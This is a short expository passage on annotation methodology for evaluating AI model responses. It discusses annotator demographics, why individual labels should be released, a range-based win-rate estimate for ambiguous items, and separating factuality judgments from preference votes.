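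Vote shares depend on who took part. If most annotators are programmers, a 70% vote for the more technical response may be weak evidence of what other users prefer. Vote shares alone also can't show whether two items with the same 60–40 split divided the same people or different ones. For both reasons, datasets should include individual labels with anonymous annotator IDs.

For prescriptive labels, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing an answer on every ambiguous item. Suppose the rules clearly favour model X on 50 of 100 items and model Y on 30, and either choice is defensible on the other 20. X's win rate then ranges from 50%, if all 20 go to Y, to 70%, if they all go to X. This range doesn't depend on how many annotators held each interpretation, but it can be too wide to be useful when many items are ambiguous.

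Mei and Jonas could also use both approaches in one study if they kept the questions separate. They could give annotators detailed rules and worked examples for judging whether each response contains a false claim, and retrain them until agreement was high. They could then ask which response each annotator would rather receive, give no rule for choosing, and publish every answer.
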